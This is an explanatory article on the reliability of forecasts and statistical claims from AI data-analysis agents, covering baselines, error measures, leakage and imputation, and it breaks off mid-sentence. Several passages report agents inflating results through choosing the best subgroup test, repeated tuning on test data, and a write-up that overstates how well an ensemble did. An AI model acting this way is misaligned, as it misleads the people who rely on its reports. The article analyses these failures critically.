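# Forecasts and statistical claims produced by AI data-analysis agents: how far they can be trusted

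## How an AI agent produces a forecast, and how a forecast is judged

A data-analysis agent is a language model that writes and runs code on a dataset, reads the output and chooses its next step, repeating this until it reports a result. Someone who gives it monthly sales and asks for next year's figures can have a cleaned table, several fitted models, a forecast and accuracy scores within minutes, often without having looked at any of the steps. These forecasts are of numerical series such as sales, electricity load or hospital admissions. Agents also make statistical claims, for instance that a price rise lowered demand, and these need a different kind of evidence.

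Only rough figures exist for how many people work this way. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) reports that 20% of quantitative social scientists and 39% of economists regularly use coding agents. It takes these numbers from Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 researchers that Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers ran in February and March 2026. Anthropic sells Claude Code, the agent most users in the survey had, and the invitation offered access to paid Claude accounts, so the sample probably overrepresents people who were already curious. But the survey counted only people who used a command-line tool more than once a week, which excludes those who use agents through a desktop app. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) surveyed 322 members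 of a public-policy research association between 29 April and 20 May 2026. It found that 29% had used AI coding tools, and that 80% named accuracy, reliability or usefulness as a worry that held them back from using AI more. Both surveys' usage figures are likely to be low by now. Gunsilius and colleagues cite an estimate that annualized spending on AI coding applications rose from about $4.4 billion in 2025 to $34 billion by September 2026, though most of that money presumably pays for software development rather than statistics.

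### The loop

A language model on its own only produces text. According to Gunsilius and colleagues, it becomes an agent when an ordinary program, the harness, carries out the actions it names. The model writes the name of an action, such as "run this script", in a prescribed format, and the harness carries it out and appends the result to the text that the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer. In data analysis, the model plans a step and writes code for it, the harness runs the code, and the model reads the output and revises. If the first script crashes because the date column contains text, the model receives the error message and writes a second script that converts the dates.

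The model draws each word or word fragment at random from a probability distribution, so the same data and request can lead to different analyses on different runs. The harness can log every message, command and result, and that log is often the only way for a reader to find out how the agent got from the raw data to the final number.

Running the code helps most with mistakes that produce an error message. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, compared agents with plain chatbots. The agents removed almost all loud failures, in which a script crashes or leaves out a result, but only about half of the silent ones, in which the script runs and returns a wrong value. Most of the remaining failures were therefore silent. For example, a script that sorts months alphabetically before fitting a seasonal model fails silently because it still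 prints a forecast.

Agents vary widely in how much freedom they give the model. Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 systems in *LLM-Based Data Science Agents*. Some follow a fixed sequence (clean, build features, fit, evaluate), while others revise the plan in response to intermediate results. More than 90% of the 45 had no explicit trust and safety mechanisms. That category includes privacy, fairness and auditability as well as protection against overconfident errors, so the figure does not measure how often the systems produce wrong results. More important for forecasting, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Agents for Time-Series*, a survey of 47 papers, that the stages depend on each other, so an error in an early one can invalidate everything after it.

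### From raw series to report

An invented series makes the stages easier to follow. A clinic has counted its visits every month for six years. Winters are busy, August is quiet, and the numbers creep upwards. The first 60 months are the training data. The last 12 are held-out data, which means that the agent may not use them while it fits and chooses models, and that its forecasts get their score on them afterwards. July and August of year 3 are blank because the clinic was changing its software. The last training year and the held-out year look like this:

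| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 (training) | 620 | 600 | 560 | 520 | 500 | 470 | 450 | 440 | 490 | 530 | 570 | 610 |
| Year 6 (held out) | 650 | 618 | 590 | 540 | 524 | 496 | 468 | 470 | 508 | 560 | 588 | 636 |

*TimeSeriesScientist* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that divides this work among four roles: Curator, Planner, Forecaster and Reporter. Each role is a language model with its own instructions and tools. The default model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

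The Curator cleans the data and fills gaps. It computes basic statistics, counts missing values and outliers, and picks a treatment for each from a menu. The options for gaps are interpolation, carrying the previous value forward or the next value backward, the mean, the median, dropping the month, and zero. The choice matters even for two blank months. A straight line from June to September of year 3 passes above the summer dip, so the filled values will be too high. Zeros would enter every later model as two months in which nobody came. One of the outlier rules flags any value more than 1.5 interquartile ranges outside the middle half of its neighbours. That rule can't distinguish a typing error from a real influenza peak, and the menu allows the Curator to clip or smooth away either. The Curator then draws plots and writes a summary of trend, seasonality and stationarity (whether the series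 keeps the same mean and variance over time).

The next step in most pipelines is feature engineering, which means creating columns that a model can use as inputs, such as visits one month earlier, visits twelve months earlier, and the number of working days in the month. Linear regression and tree-based methods need such columns to detect a seasonal pattern. The seasonal models described below have the season built in, which is one reason they remain popular for short series.

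To fit the forecast, the Planner is instructed to choose the three most suitable models from a library of 21, with a range of settings to try for each. The system then scores the settings on a validation set, which is data set aside for comparing candidates, and keeps those with the lowest percentage error. For the clinic series, it could fit the models on months 1 to 48 and validate them on months 49 to 60, without using any data from year 6.

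The Forecaster decides how to combine the remaining models. If the best model leads the runner-up by at least 5% in validation loss, the Forecaster can use it alone. Otherwise it can take an average weighted by validation performance or, where the models disagree badly, a median or trimmed mean. Zhao and colleagues require the Forecaster to fix the method and weights before it uses the held-out months, as one would require of a human analyst. The Reporter then writes up the forecast, each model's errors, the reasons for the choices and a record of the steps.

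The main weakness is that the library has no seasonal-naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same month one year earlier. It does include a random walk, which repeats the last observed value. The Planner can therefore rank three models without testing whether the best one is more accurate than repeating last year's values. By contrast, *TimeCopilot* (Garza and Rosillo, 2025) describes an agent whose toolkit includes the seasonal-naive rule. The agent starts with simple statistical baselines and moves to more complex models only when they are needed.

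Zhao and colleagues print a sample output for one slice of an electricity-consumption dataset, on which the system combined ARIMA (40%), exponential smoothing (35%) and a random forest (25%). The combination had an average error of 393.83 units, compared with 377.15 for exponential smoothing alone and 390.10 for ARIMA alone, so it did worse than two of its three members. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless write in their case study that the ensemble reduced the errors of the individual models. They also describe a series without a persistent long-term trend and list Prophet among the chosen models, whereas the printed report describes a strong upward trend and has a random forest in Prophet's place. Perhaps the text and the printout come from different runs, but either way readers need to check the explanation and the numbers separately. The printed report does recommend reviewing the weights.

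### Four ways to carry a season forward

The seasonal-naive forecast for January of year 6 is the value for January of year 5, or 620. In general, the forecast for month t is y(t − 12), where y is the observed number of visits. According to the textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit*, no method can beat this rule when each value equals the value one seasonal cycle earlier plus random noise. That condition doesn't hold here because the clinic is growing. The rule misses a year of growth, so all twelve of its forecasts for year 6 are too low.

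Exponential smoothing, in the seasonal version that goes by the name of Holt-Winters, keeps three running estimates: a level, a slope and one seasonal adjustment per calendar month. The forecast h months ahead is

level + h × slope + seasonal adjustment for that month.

Each new observation moves the estimates by a fraction of the latest forecast error, so recent months affect them more than old ones. If the level at the end of year 5 is 537 visits, the slope is 1.25 visits a month and the January adjustment is +97, the forecast for January is 537 + 1.25 + 97, or about 635. The slope adds 15 visits over a year, so if the seasonal pattern is steady, each forecast is last year's value for the same month plus 15.

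Seasonal ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) works with differences between the same months of successive years. A simple member of the family is

y(t) = y(t − 12) + c + φ × [y(t − 1) − y(t − 13)] + error.

The constant c accounts for the growth, and φ (phi) is the share of last month's excess over the year before that is expected to persist. If c = 7.5, φ = 0.5 and December of year 5 had 35 more visits than the previous December, January's forecast is 620 + 7.5 + 17.5 = 645. The forecast excess over the previous year then falls to 20 in February and 17.5 in March, and settles towards 15. A busy December therefore raises this model's forecasts for the months that follow, while the seasonal-naive rule doesn't use December's figure until it forecasts the next December.

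Prophet, an open-source forecasting program from Facebook, treats the problem as curve fitting:

y(t) = trend(t) + season(t) + holidays(t) + error.

Prophet models the trend as a line that can bend at several dates, and the seasonal pattern as a sum of sine and cosine waves that repeats every year. It fits both to all the training months together, so one unusually busy December barely changes its January forecast. It then extends the last slope of the trend into the future. If growth sped up in year 4, Prophet can bend the line there, and it will then forecast the faster growth through year 6 even if the clinic's actual growth slows.

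None of the four is right in general, so the analyst has to use data to find which one suits the clinic. The answer depends on how the analyst scores them.

### Scoring a forecast

Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, recommends testing forecasts in the situation where people will use them, against reasonable alternatives, and with criteria set in advance. For the clinic, that means forecasting all of year 6 from the end of year 5 and comparing the result with the seasonal-naive forecast. The textbook chapter *Forecasting demand sales and campaign performance* says every model must beat the seasonal-naive forecast before anyone uses it to make a planning decision.

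Suppose that the agent settles on exponential smoothing and forecasts last year's values plus 15. Four common measures, all computed on the twelve held-out months, then give:

| Measure | Question it answers | Seasonal-naive | Exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | By how many visits does the forecast miss in an average month? | 24 | 9 |
| MAPE | By what percentage does it miss? | 4.4% | 1.6% |
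| MASE | How large is the miss beside the seasonal-naive error on the training data? | 1.2 | 0.45 |
| R-squared | How much of the variation around the mean does the forecast account for? | 0.83 | 0.97 |

MAE, the mean absolute error, is the average distance between forecast and outcome, ignoring the sign. It is measured in visits, so a manager can convert it into staff hours. MAPE, the mean absolute percentage error, divides each miss by the actual value before averaging, so a large clinic can be compared with a small one. It also weights the months unevenly. A miss of 30 visits is a 4.6% error in January and a 6.4% error in August, and the percentage error is undefined for a month with no visits.

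*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) introduced the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a forecast's MAE by the MAE of the seasonal-naive rule on the training data. If the rule's training error was 20 visits for the clinic, exponential smoothing scores 9/20 = 0.45. A score of 1 means the forecast did no better than the rule did in the training years, but the held-out year may have been harder to predict. In year 6, the seasonal-naive rule scores 24/20 = 1.2. A model with a MASE of 1.1 would look like a failure even though it beat the rule over the same twelve months, so a good report gives the MASE of both the model and the rule.

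R-squared is one minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared deviations of the data from their mean. It compares the forecast with a flat line at the average, which is a weak baseline for any series with a strong seasonal pattern. On the clinic data, copying last year's figures gives an R-squared of 0.83.

A single number per month also doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is. A prediction interval gives a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, so it helps with what planners usually want to know, which is how bad the outcome could be. Intervals are judged by their coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. Over many months, 95% intervals should contain about 95% of outcomes. Twelve months are too few to measure coverage precisely. If the stated 95% intervals actually covered only 80% of outcomes, and the months were independent,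 11 or 12 of the 12 outcomes would still fall inside them more than a quarter of the time.

A model can do well or badly on a single held-out year by luck, so rolling-origin evaluation repeats the forecast from successive cut-off dates. The agent fits the model on months 1 to 36 and forecasts the next twelve months, then does the same with months 1 to 37, and so on up to months 1 to 48. That gives 13 forecasts and 156 errors inside the training period, with year 6 still unused. Because the forecasts overlap, the errors carry less information than 156 independent ones, but they show whether the model does well consistently or only in one year.

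All of these scores are valid only if no information from the test period was used to build or choose the model. Leakage means building or choosing a model with information that would not be available when the forecast is made. For example, an agent might fill in a missing value for December of year 5 by interpolating between November and the following January.

### Fit, forecast and significance

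An agent's report on the clinic might make three claims: the model explains 98% of the variation in visits, next year's forecast will be accurate to within 2%, and the text-message reminders that the clinic introduced in year 4 significantly raised attendance. Each claim could be true while the other two are false, even though they sound like one finding.

The sentence about 98% describes fit to past data. The evidence for it is the size of the residuals, the gaps between the model's values and the training data. Small residuals are weak evidence of future accuracy, because the model was fitted to the same months it reproduces. A flexible enough model can reproduce all 60 training months exactly and still fail in month 61. The statistician Rob Hyndman writes in SAS's *Rob Hyndman on Measuring Forecast Accuracy* (2016), "A model that fits the data well does not necessarily forecast well."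 The course slides *Introduction to Time Series Analysis* point out that fitted values are often not true forecasts, since the parameters come from the whole series. Even a model that always predicts the average uses an average that includes later months.

Evidence that a forecast will be accurate next year has to come from months that were not used to fit the model. The textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* states that only performance on new data can determine accuracy. A convincing report would give the model's error on the held-out months, the seasonal-naive forecast's error on the same months and, ideally, the rolling-origin results. Even these results are a good guide to next year only if conditions stay similar. If a second clinic opens across the street in year 7, for example, the record from year 6 is of little use.

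The usual evidence that the reminders had an effect is a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if they had none. If someone fixes the analysis before looking at the data and the test is valid, p falls below 0.05 at most 5% of the time when there is no true effect. Gunsilius and colleagues explain why an agent's usual way of working breaks this guarantee. In their example, an agent studies a minimum-wage increase, looks at teenagers and at adults, and reports on whichever group shows the larger response. Even if the code is correct and the description honest, the 5% limit is no longer guaranteed, because the agent used the same data to choose the test and to compute its result. Inspecting the data and revising the model, as the agent does in its loop, is enough to cause this problem even without any intention to find an effect.

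Even a short search can easily produce a false finding. Suppose an agent tests the reminders separately for children, adults, morning visits, evening visits and walk-ins, and then reports the best of the five results. If the reminders did nothing and the tests are independent, the agent still has about a 23% chance of finding p below 0.05 (1 − 0.95⁵). It can guard against this by fixing the analysis in advance, testing the chosen claim on data that had no role in choosing it, or correcting the p-value for the search. A low MASE does not replace any of these safeguards. The exponential smoothing model forecasts year 6 well without a term for reminders, and a real effect of two extra visits a month would hardly show in its errors.

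## How a reported accuracy figure can mislead

An accuracy figure can be calculated correctly and still be a poor guide to next year's errors. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in *Model validation in machine learning* that a score can be inflated without misconduct or a defective model. The four calculations below use invented numbers and involve no leakage. Each depends on assumptions that real series break to some degree.

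### A high R-squared that loses to last year's values

Take a larger clinic with busier winters, whose monthly visits in the held-out year have a standard deviation of 150. An agent's model has a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 45 visits. The RMSE is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count for more than they do in the MAE. The model's R-squared is

1 − 45²/150² = 0.91.

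That figure is less impressive when compared with the same figure for the seasonal-naive forecast, whose RMSE of 30 gives 1 − 30²/150² = 0.96. The MAEs are 36 visits for the model and 24 for the seasonal-naive rule, so the manager would do better to copy last year's figures. If the rule also missed by an average of 24 visits on the training data, the model's MASE is 36/24 = 1.5.

The calculation assumes that R-squared measures variation around the mean of the held-out year. Some programs use the training mean instead, which can only raise the result. R-squared also depends on how much the series varies. The same RMSE of 45 would give an R-squared of 0.44 at a clinic where visits had a standard deviation of 60. If the comparison is with the seasonal-naive forecast instead of the flat line, the figure for the larger clinic is 1 − 45²/30² = −1.25.

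Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, report that they regularly find papers at leading AI conferences, some of them prize-winning, with inadequate benchmarks, such as non-seasonal models for long forecasts of seasonal series. They also warn against judging a forecast by a chart, because one that repeats the latest value follows the real curve one step late and looks excellent. Readers notice the small horizontal gap between the curves, but the error is the vertical gap. In weather forecasting, the usual benchmarks are climatology (the long-run average for the time of year) and persistence (no change from the latest observation). *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026), which sets out the evidence that should accompany forecasts for smallholder farmers, asks for a comparison with one of these benchmarks and with leading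 open-source models.

### Twenty features without information

An agent can produce twenty feature columns in seconds. Suppose that none of them has anything to do with the number of visits. A linear regression will still find weights that reduce its errors on the training data. With k irrelevant features and n observations, the expected R-squared on the training data is

k/(n − 1),

so 20 features on 60 months give 20/59, or 0.34. The formula assumes a regression with a constant term, independent observations, normally distributed noise, and features picked without looking at the outcome. The noise can vary around its mean in n − 1 independent directions, and each feature lets the regression absorb one of them. At 59 features the fit is perfect.

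The twenty features make forecasts for new months worse. If the features are normally distributed, the regression's expected squared error is about 53% higher than if it always forecast the training average. Adjusted R-squared would be zero on average in this example because it penalises each feature in the final model. But it doesn't penalise features that were tried and discarded. If an agent tries 200 useless columns and keeps the 20 that correlate best with visits, adjusted R-squared will usually be well above zero too.

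Monthly data seldom satisfy the independence assumption. Visits and many candidate features drift slowly, and two series that both rise over six years will correlate even if neither affects the other. The effective number of observations is then below 60, and the spurious R-squared is above 0.34. In a medical example from Baygin and colleagues, 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people count as only 30 observations if the claim is about new people.

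### The best of twenty models

Suppose an agent tries twenty models that are all equally good, each with a true MAE of 36. Their scores on the held-out data differ by luck, independently and with a standard deviation of 4. For normally distributed scores, the lowest of twenty lies on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean. The winner will therefore show an MAE of about

36 − 1.87 × 4 = 28.5

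and go back to 36 on fresh data. The number of candidates matters less than one might guess, since the best of five would show about 31 and the best of a hundred about 26. Different settings of one model count as candidates, and so do versions that the agent tried and dropped from its report.

The assumption of independence is unrealistic because all twenty models face the same twelve months, so an unforeseeable influenza wave hurts every one of them. This shared luck moves all the scores together, so only the luck particular to each model can separate a winner from the rest. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, that particular luck has a standard deviation of 4 × √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5 the winner would score about 30.7, and at 0.9 about 33.6. If the twenty models gave identical forecasts, there would be no selection effect. Shared luck still makes the winner's score uncertain,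 but it is as likely to raise the score as to lower it.

Comparing models is still useful because it tends to find the better ones when some really are better, but the winner's score in that comparison overstates its accuracy. Baygin and colleagues therefore count any data used to choose a model as development data, whatever the analyst calls them. If the agent chooses a model on a validation set, as the system that Zhao and colleagues describe does, the winner's score on separate held-out data is free of this bias, as long as the agent doesn't reconsider its choice after seeing that score.

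### Twelve months are a small sample

Suppose that a model's 80% prediction intervals are exactly right, so that each month has an 80% chance of falling inside. On 12 months the observed coverage has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2/12) = 0.115.

An agent could report coverage of 67% (8 of 12) or 92% (11 of 12) for the same perfectly calibrated intervals. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take 400 months of data, or more than 33 years.

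Even the standard error of 0.115 is optimistic, because it is calculated as if the months were independent. If an agent forecasts a whole year from one starting point and starts too low, it is likely to miss several months in the same direction. If the hits and misses of any two months had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would be 0.24.

Short tests also make the best model's score more misleading. For the model with an RMSE of 45 and an MAE of 36, individual absolute errors have a standard deviation of √(45² − 36²) = 27. Over twelve independent months, its measured MAE has a standard error of 7.8, almost twice the 4 assumed above. Among twenty such models with independent scores, the best would have a measured MAE of about 21. This is lower than the seasonal-naive forecast's 24, although all twenty models are really much worse than that forecast. If the scores had a correlation of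 0.9, the best would be about 31, so the size of this effect in practice depends on how different the models are.

Armstrong lists a large sample of forecast errors among the standard requirements for testing a method. To get a larger sample, Hewamalage and colleagues recommend a rolling origin for most practical work, which means repeating the forecast from successive starting points.

### Leakage and how often researchers have found it

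All four calculations kept the test data out of the model, a protection that leakage removes. The best-known count of leakage is in Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. They collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields, which together identified 294 papers with errors, and every review had found leakage. They call the figure a lower bound because most reviewers had read only the papers, not the code. They gathered reviews that reported errors rather than a random sample of research, so the figure is not a rate. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. Temporal leakage appears in only four of its 41 entries, so the list offers little evidence on how common leakage is in forecasting. The mistakes it records were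 also made by human analysts, before agents were in common use.

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types. The clinic examples are added here.

| Type of leakage | How it could enter the clinic's forecast |
|---|---|
| No test set | The agent scores the model on the 60 months it used for fitting |
| Preprocessing on training and test data together | It scales visits with the mean of all 72 months |
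| Feature selection on training and test data together | It keeps the features that correlate best with visits over all 72 months |
| Duplicates | An export error puts one month's record on both sides of the split |
| Illegitimate features | It uses the number of prescriptions written in the month it is forecasting |
| Temporal leakage | It trains on year 6 and tests on year 4 |
| Dependence between training and test data | It trains on year 6 at a neighbouring clinic that the same influenza wave hit |
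| Sampling bias in the test data | It leaves epidemic months out of the test |

They also reworked published predictions of civil war. Four of twelve papers claimed a large advantage for complex machine-learning models over logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, and all four had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled gaps in the training and test data together. Two others reused a dataset with gaps filled in that way, and the fourth used stand-ins for the outcome as predictors. After correction, the complex models had no substantial advantage. Leakage can therefore change which model appears best as well as how good it appears.

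### Random splits

Most general-purpose machine-learning code splits data at random. In a time series, this puts training months before and after the test months, so the model is tested on filling gaps rather than forecasting. For example, in year 5 the first clinic had 600 visits in February and 520 in April. A straight line between them gives 560 for March, exactly the recorded number, but a forecast made at the end of February could not have used April's figure.

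Hewamalage and colleagues defend random splits only when a model predicts each value solely from a fixed number of earlier ones and its errors are uncorrelated over time. In that situation, ordinary cross-validation (fitting on most of the data, testing on the rest and rotating the parts) gives a valid estimate of the model's error. They prefer it for short series, where a rolling origin leaves very little data for the earliest fits. When the errors are correlated, cross-validation understates the true error. Exponential smoothing in its usual form can't use random splits because it has to step through the months in order.

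The largest drops in accuracy come from sensor data. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) examines models that diagnose faults in machine bearings from vibration recordings. Many researchers split one bearing's recording between the training and test sets, which leaks information from one to the other. In four earlier studies that separated the data more strictly, accuracy dropped from nearly 100% to between about 40% and 60%. Part of this drop could come from having fewer bearings to train on. To check for this, Vieira and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and changed only the test data, and they still attribute the loss to leakage. They also found leakage in most of the 18 papers from 2025 that they examined. The models classify faults rather than forecast, so the size of the drop doesn't carry over to forecasting,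 but an agent that cuts one long sensor series into examples can make the same mistake.

### Overlapping windows

Neural networks usually learn from windows, each consisting of a stretch of past values and the value to predict. Consecutive windows of length T that move forward by s steps share T − s observations, as Parkar, Pandey and colleagues (2026) explain in *ST-GAT*, a paper on detecting network attacks. For example, thirteen-month windows that move one month at a time share twelve months with the next window. If an agent cuts the data into windows before assigning them to training and test sets, the same months can appear in both sets.

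Some overlap is harmless. For example, a forecast for January may use December as an input even if December is in the training data. A training window that contains test months is a problem, whether those months are inputs or values to predict.

That distinction helps explain the results of Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*. They trained a recurrent neural network on 1,462 daily temperatures and compared cutting the data into windows before the split with cutting it afterwards. Under ten-fold cross-validation, cutting first lowered the RMSE from 2.89 to 2.30 degrees in the worst case, an apparent improvement of 20.5%. With a single split into an earlier and a later part, the difference was between −2.5% and +2.6%. This makes sense because in ten-fold cross-validation the training windows from just after a test block include values from that block, while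 after a chronological split all the training windows come before the test values.

The evidence comes from only one dataset and one kind of model, and some of it is noisy. In another configuration, with an apparent gain of 19%, the leak-free RMSE varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is larger than the 0.40 gap. Even the leak-free version of ten-fold cross-validation trains on blocks from after the test block, so the comparison isolates the effect of the windows but does not reproduce a real forecast.

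### Steps taken before the split

An agent often cleans and transforms the whole table before setting aside data for testing. Hewamalage and colleagues list smoothing, decomposition into trend and season, normalisation and extracting summary features as steps that leak information from the test period when applied to the full series. Normalisation passes on only a mean and a standard deviation, which is often harmless, though on a growing series even the mean reveals that later values are higher. Smoothing with a centred moving average is worse, because the smoothed value for December of year 5 is calculated partly from months in year 6. Gap filling can leak in the same way.

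Feature selection can inflate the accuracy figure more because it uses the outcome. An agent that screens 200 useless columns against all 72 months will keep some that happen to match the outcome in year 6, and these improve accuracy only on those held-out months. The remedy is to split the data first, compute every mean, filter and selection from the training months alone, and apply the results unchanged to the test months. In a rolling-origin evaluation, the agent has to repeat this at each starting point, which takes more computing time.

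### Values that nobody had yet

Visits may depend on the weather, so an agent might add each month's average temperature to the model. But next January's temperature is not available in December. A test with observed temperatures measures how well the model would do with a perfect weather forecast. That can be a reasonable thing to test, but it has to be stated in the report. For a realistic test, the agent needs the weather forecasts that were available at the time. Holidays and the number of working days don't cause this problem, because the calendar is known years ahead.

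A forecast can rely on data that arrive hours too late. In an example from Hewamalage and colleagues, a model for the next day uses summary statistics for the whole current day, so nobody can run it before midnight. For people who work from nine to five, it is then a same-day forecast. Agencies also revise official statistics, so *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls for data exactly as they stood on the forecast date. An agent working from an ordinary spreadsheet can't tell without help which values were available by then, because the spreadsheet doesn't record when each value became known.

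Lê, Abel and Laforge (2026), in *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?*, measured how much a model's accuracy is inflated by records from after the prediction date. Their models predicted which students would pass an online course, using data on 32,593 enrolments. With records from the first seven days only, their random forest reached an AUC of 0.715. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen successful student above an unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the researchers deliberately included later records, the "day 7" AUC rose to 0.967, and assessment records accounted for nearly all of the rise. The best model that used no later records reached only 0.860, even with eight weeks of data.

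As a safeguard, they remove records dated after the forecast date from every source table before joining or averaging anything, and they stop the program if any feature uses a later record. They still had to assume that students' marks were visible on the day of submission, because the dataset contains no release dates.

A correct split between training and test data doesn't prevent an inflated accuracy figure if a column is built from the outcome. Korkmaz (2026), in *bioLeak*, simulated 40 patients with three measurements each and kept each patient's data on one side of the split. The predictors were mostly noise, and the AUC was 0.54. Adding a column with each patient's average outcome raised the AUC to 0.92. A column called "visits per working day" would inflate the clinic's accuracy figure in the same way.

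### One test set, many looks

An agent often fits a model, reads the held-out score, changes a setting and scores the model again. After twenty rounds, it has used the held-out months to choose its model, so the final score has the bias of the best of twenty. This can happen even if every script is free of errors and splits the data correctly. The bias may be somewhat smaller than it would be with twenty independent models, because successive versions of one model resemble each other. The report will usually contain only the last score, so a reader needs the log to count the attempts.

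*Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* describes a hypothetical group that trains a rainfall model on data from 2000 to 2020 and reports good results for 2021 to 2025. A funder pays to distribute the forecasts, which turn out much worse than the evaluation indicated. The proposed standard requires groups to describe precisely how they split the data and any model selection or tuning they did on the test data.

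### Test data inside a pretrained model

Some agents can use forecasting models pretrained on large collections of time series. If the test series was in that collection, the accuracy score can be inflated even when the agent separates its own training and test data correctly. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* calls this parametric leakage because the information is stored in the model's weights, so cleaning the dataset can't remove it.

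*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) tests how much exposure to test data during training affects the measured accuracy of Moirai, a pretrained forecasting model. The researchers compared a version trained without any of the test data with an existing version whose training data had included 0.1% of it. The exposed version's mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) was 8 percentage points lower on average on short horizons, and for the largest model the gap was 34 points across all horizons. This gap is surprisingly large for so little overlap, and other differences may explain part of it, since the existing version came from an earlier publication and was trained on a different collection of series.

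This kind of leakage is unlikely for a clinic's private records but a serious concern for well-known public series. The safest test for those series uses data from months after the pretrained model was finished.

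## Missing data filled with estimated or synthetic values

The calculations so far treated every monthly count as real, but many datasets have gaps. Many forecasting methods need a value for every month, so an agent usually fills the gaps by imputation, which replaces each missing value with an estimate. An agent may also use synthetic augmentation, which adds generated observations or whole generated series to the real data before fitting a model. Either can be reasonable if the agent discloses it, unlike inventing data without disclosure, which is covered under audits of code and logs. The main risk is that later steps treat an estimate as if it carried as much information as a measurement.

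### Why values go missing

The first clinic lost its patient counts for July and August of year 3 because it was changing its software, which had nothing to do with the number of patients. Statisticians call such values missing completely at random. Values are missing at random, a weaker condition, if the gaps depend only on things the dataset records. If the receptionist who keeps the count often takes August off, August counts will be missing more often than those for other months, but an analyst can still estimate them from the August counts the clinic does have.

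Missing values are hardest to estimate when they are missing because of what they were. If a clinic's staff stop counting patients whenever the waiting room overflows, the missing weeks are the busiest ones, and any method that learns from the recorded weeks will fill them with numbers that are too low. An analyst can't detect this from the data alone, because a quiet week lost to a computer fault leaves the same blank. They can ask the clinic what happened or, if that isn't possible, raise the filled values by 10% or 20% and see how much the forecast changes.

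Gaps are common in automatic records too. *Validated Data Onboarding for AI Demand Forecasting on U.S. Building Meter Data* (Liang, 2026) compiled published figures for electricity meters. The share of missing readings ranged from 0.03% in an Irish trial to 17.2% in a British panel. In three US Army buildings it was about 2.6%, 7.5% and 30.5%. Gaps of more than a week accounted for most of the missing readings in the last two buildings. A filling method that works for a two-hour gap can fail badly over a two-week gap.

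### What each method does to the series

Suppose each month's visits to the first clinic were exactly 15 higher than in the same month a year earlier. The missing counts would then be 420 for July and 410 for August, compared with 440 for June and 460 for September. The last column below shows the resulting error in the August average, which a seasonal model would estimate from five Augusts.

| Method | July | August | Error in the average August |
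|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 420 | 410 | 0 |
| Mean of the other 58 training months | 503 | 503 | +19 |
| Last value carried forward | 440 | 440 | +6 |
| Straight line from June to September | 447 | 453 | +9 |
| Same month a year earlier, plus 15 | 420 | 410 | 0 |

The last method is perfect only because the example has no noise. Still, it is the only one of the four that uses the seasonal pattern, and the Curator in Zhao and colleagues' system has no similar method among its options.

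Mean filling also flattens a trend. In a growing series, it puts values that are too high into an early gap and too low into a late one. Carrying the last value forward holds the series at its old level, then produces a sudden jump when the real data resume. Drawing a straight line across the gap follows the trend well but misses any peak or trough inside it.

Filling also makes the data look less variable than they are. If 12 of 60 values are missing completely at random and an agent fills them with the mean, the variance falls by about 20%. If the observations are independent, a standard error of the mean computed from this reduced variance and a count of 60 instead of 48 is also about 20% too small. Interpolation reduces variability less, but the midpoint between two values with independent noise still has only half the noise variance of either value.

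Model-based filling estimates each missing value from the season, the trend or other columns, using a method such as regression or a random forest. If the model is about right, this distorts the trend and seasonal pattern less than other filling methods do. But the filled values follow the model exactly and lack the scatter of real months. If the agent then fits the same model to the completed series, those months have residuals close to zero, and the fit looks better than it is.

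### A gap at the cut-off date

Suppose December of year 5, the last training month, is blank. A straight line between November (570) and January of year 6 (650) gives 610, which happens to be the true count. But this estimate uses the January count, which the agent is supposed to forecast.

The seasonal ARIMA model from the clinic example shows how far the leak travels. Its forecast for January was

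620 + 7.5 + 0.5 × (December of year 5 − December of year 4),

and December of year 4 had 575 visits. With the interpolated 610, the forecast is 645. If an influenza wave had brought 750 patients in January, the interpolated December would have been 660 and the forecast 670. A quarter of the unforeseeable extra visits would have reached the forecast through the filled value. A fill that uses only the past, such as the previous December plus 15, gives 590 and a forecast of 635 whatever happens in January. With the recorded January of 650, the honest forecast misses by 15 visits and the leaky one by 5.

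The same problem can arise well inside the training period. An agent might fill a missing value for July of year 3 with the average of the July values from years 2 and 4. This is harmless when the agent forecasts year 6, but not in a rolling-origin evaluation whose first forecast starts at the end of year 3, before the year 4 value existed.

### Filled months in the test

Gaps in the held-out data do more direct harm. Take the larger clinic, where the agent's model had an MAE of 36 visits, and suppose that 3 of the 12 held-out months are blank. If the agent fills them with the model's own seasonal pattern and scores them as if they were real, the error in those three months is zero by construction. If the nine real months have an average error of 36, the report shows

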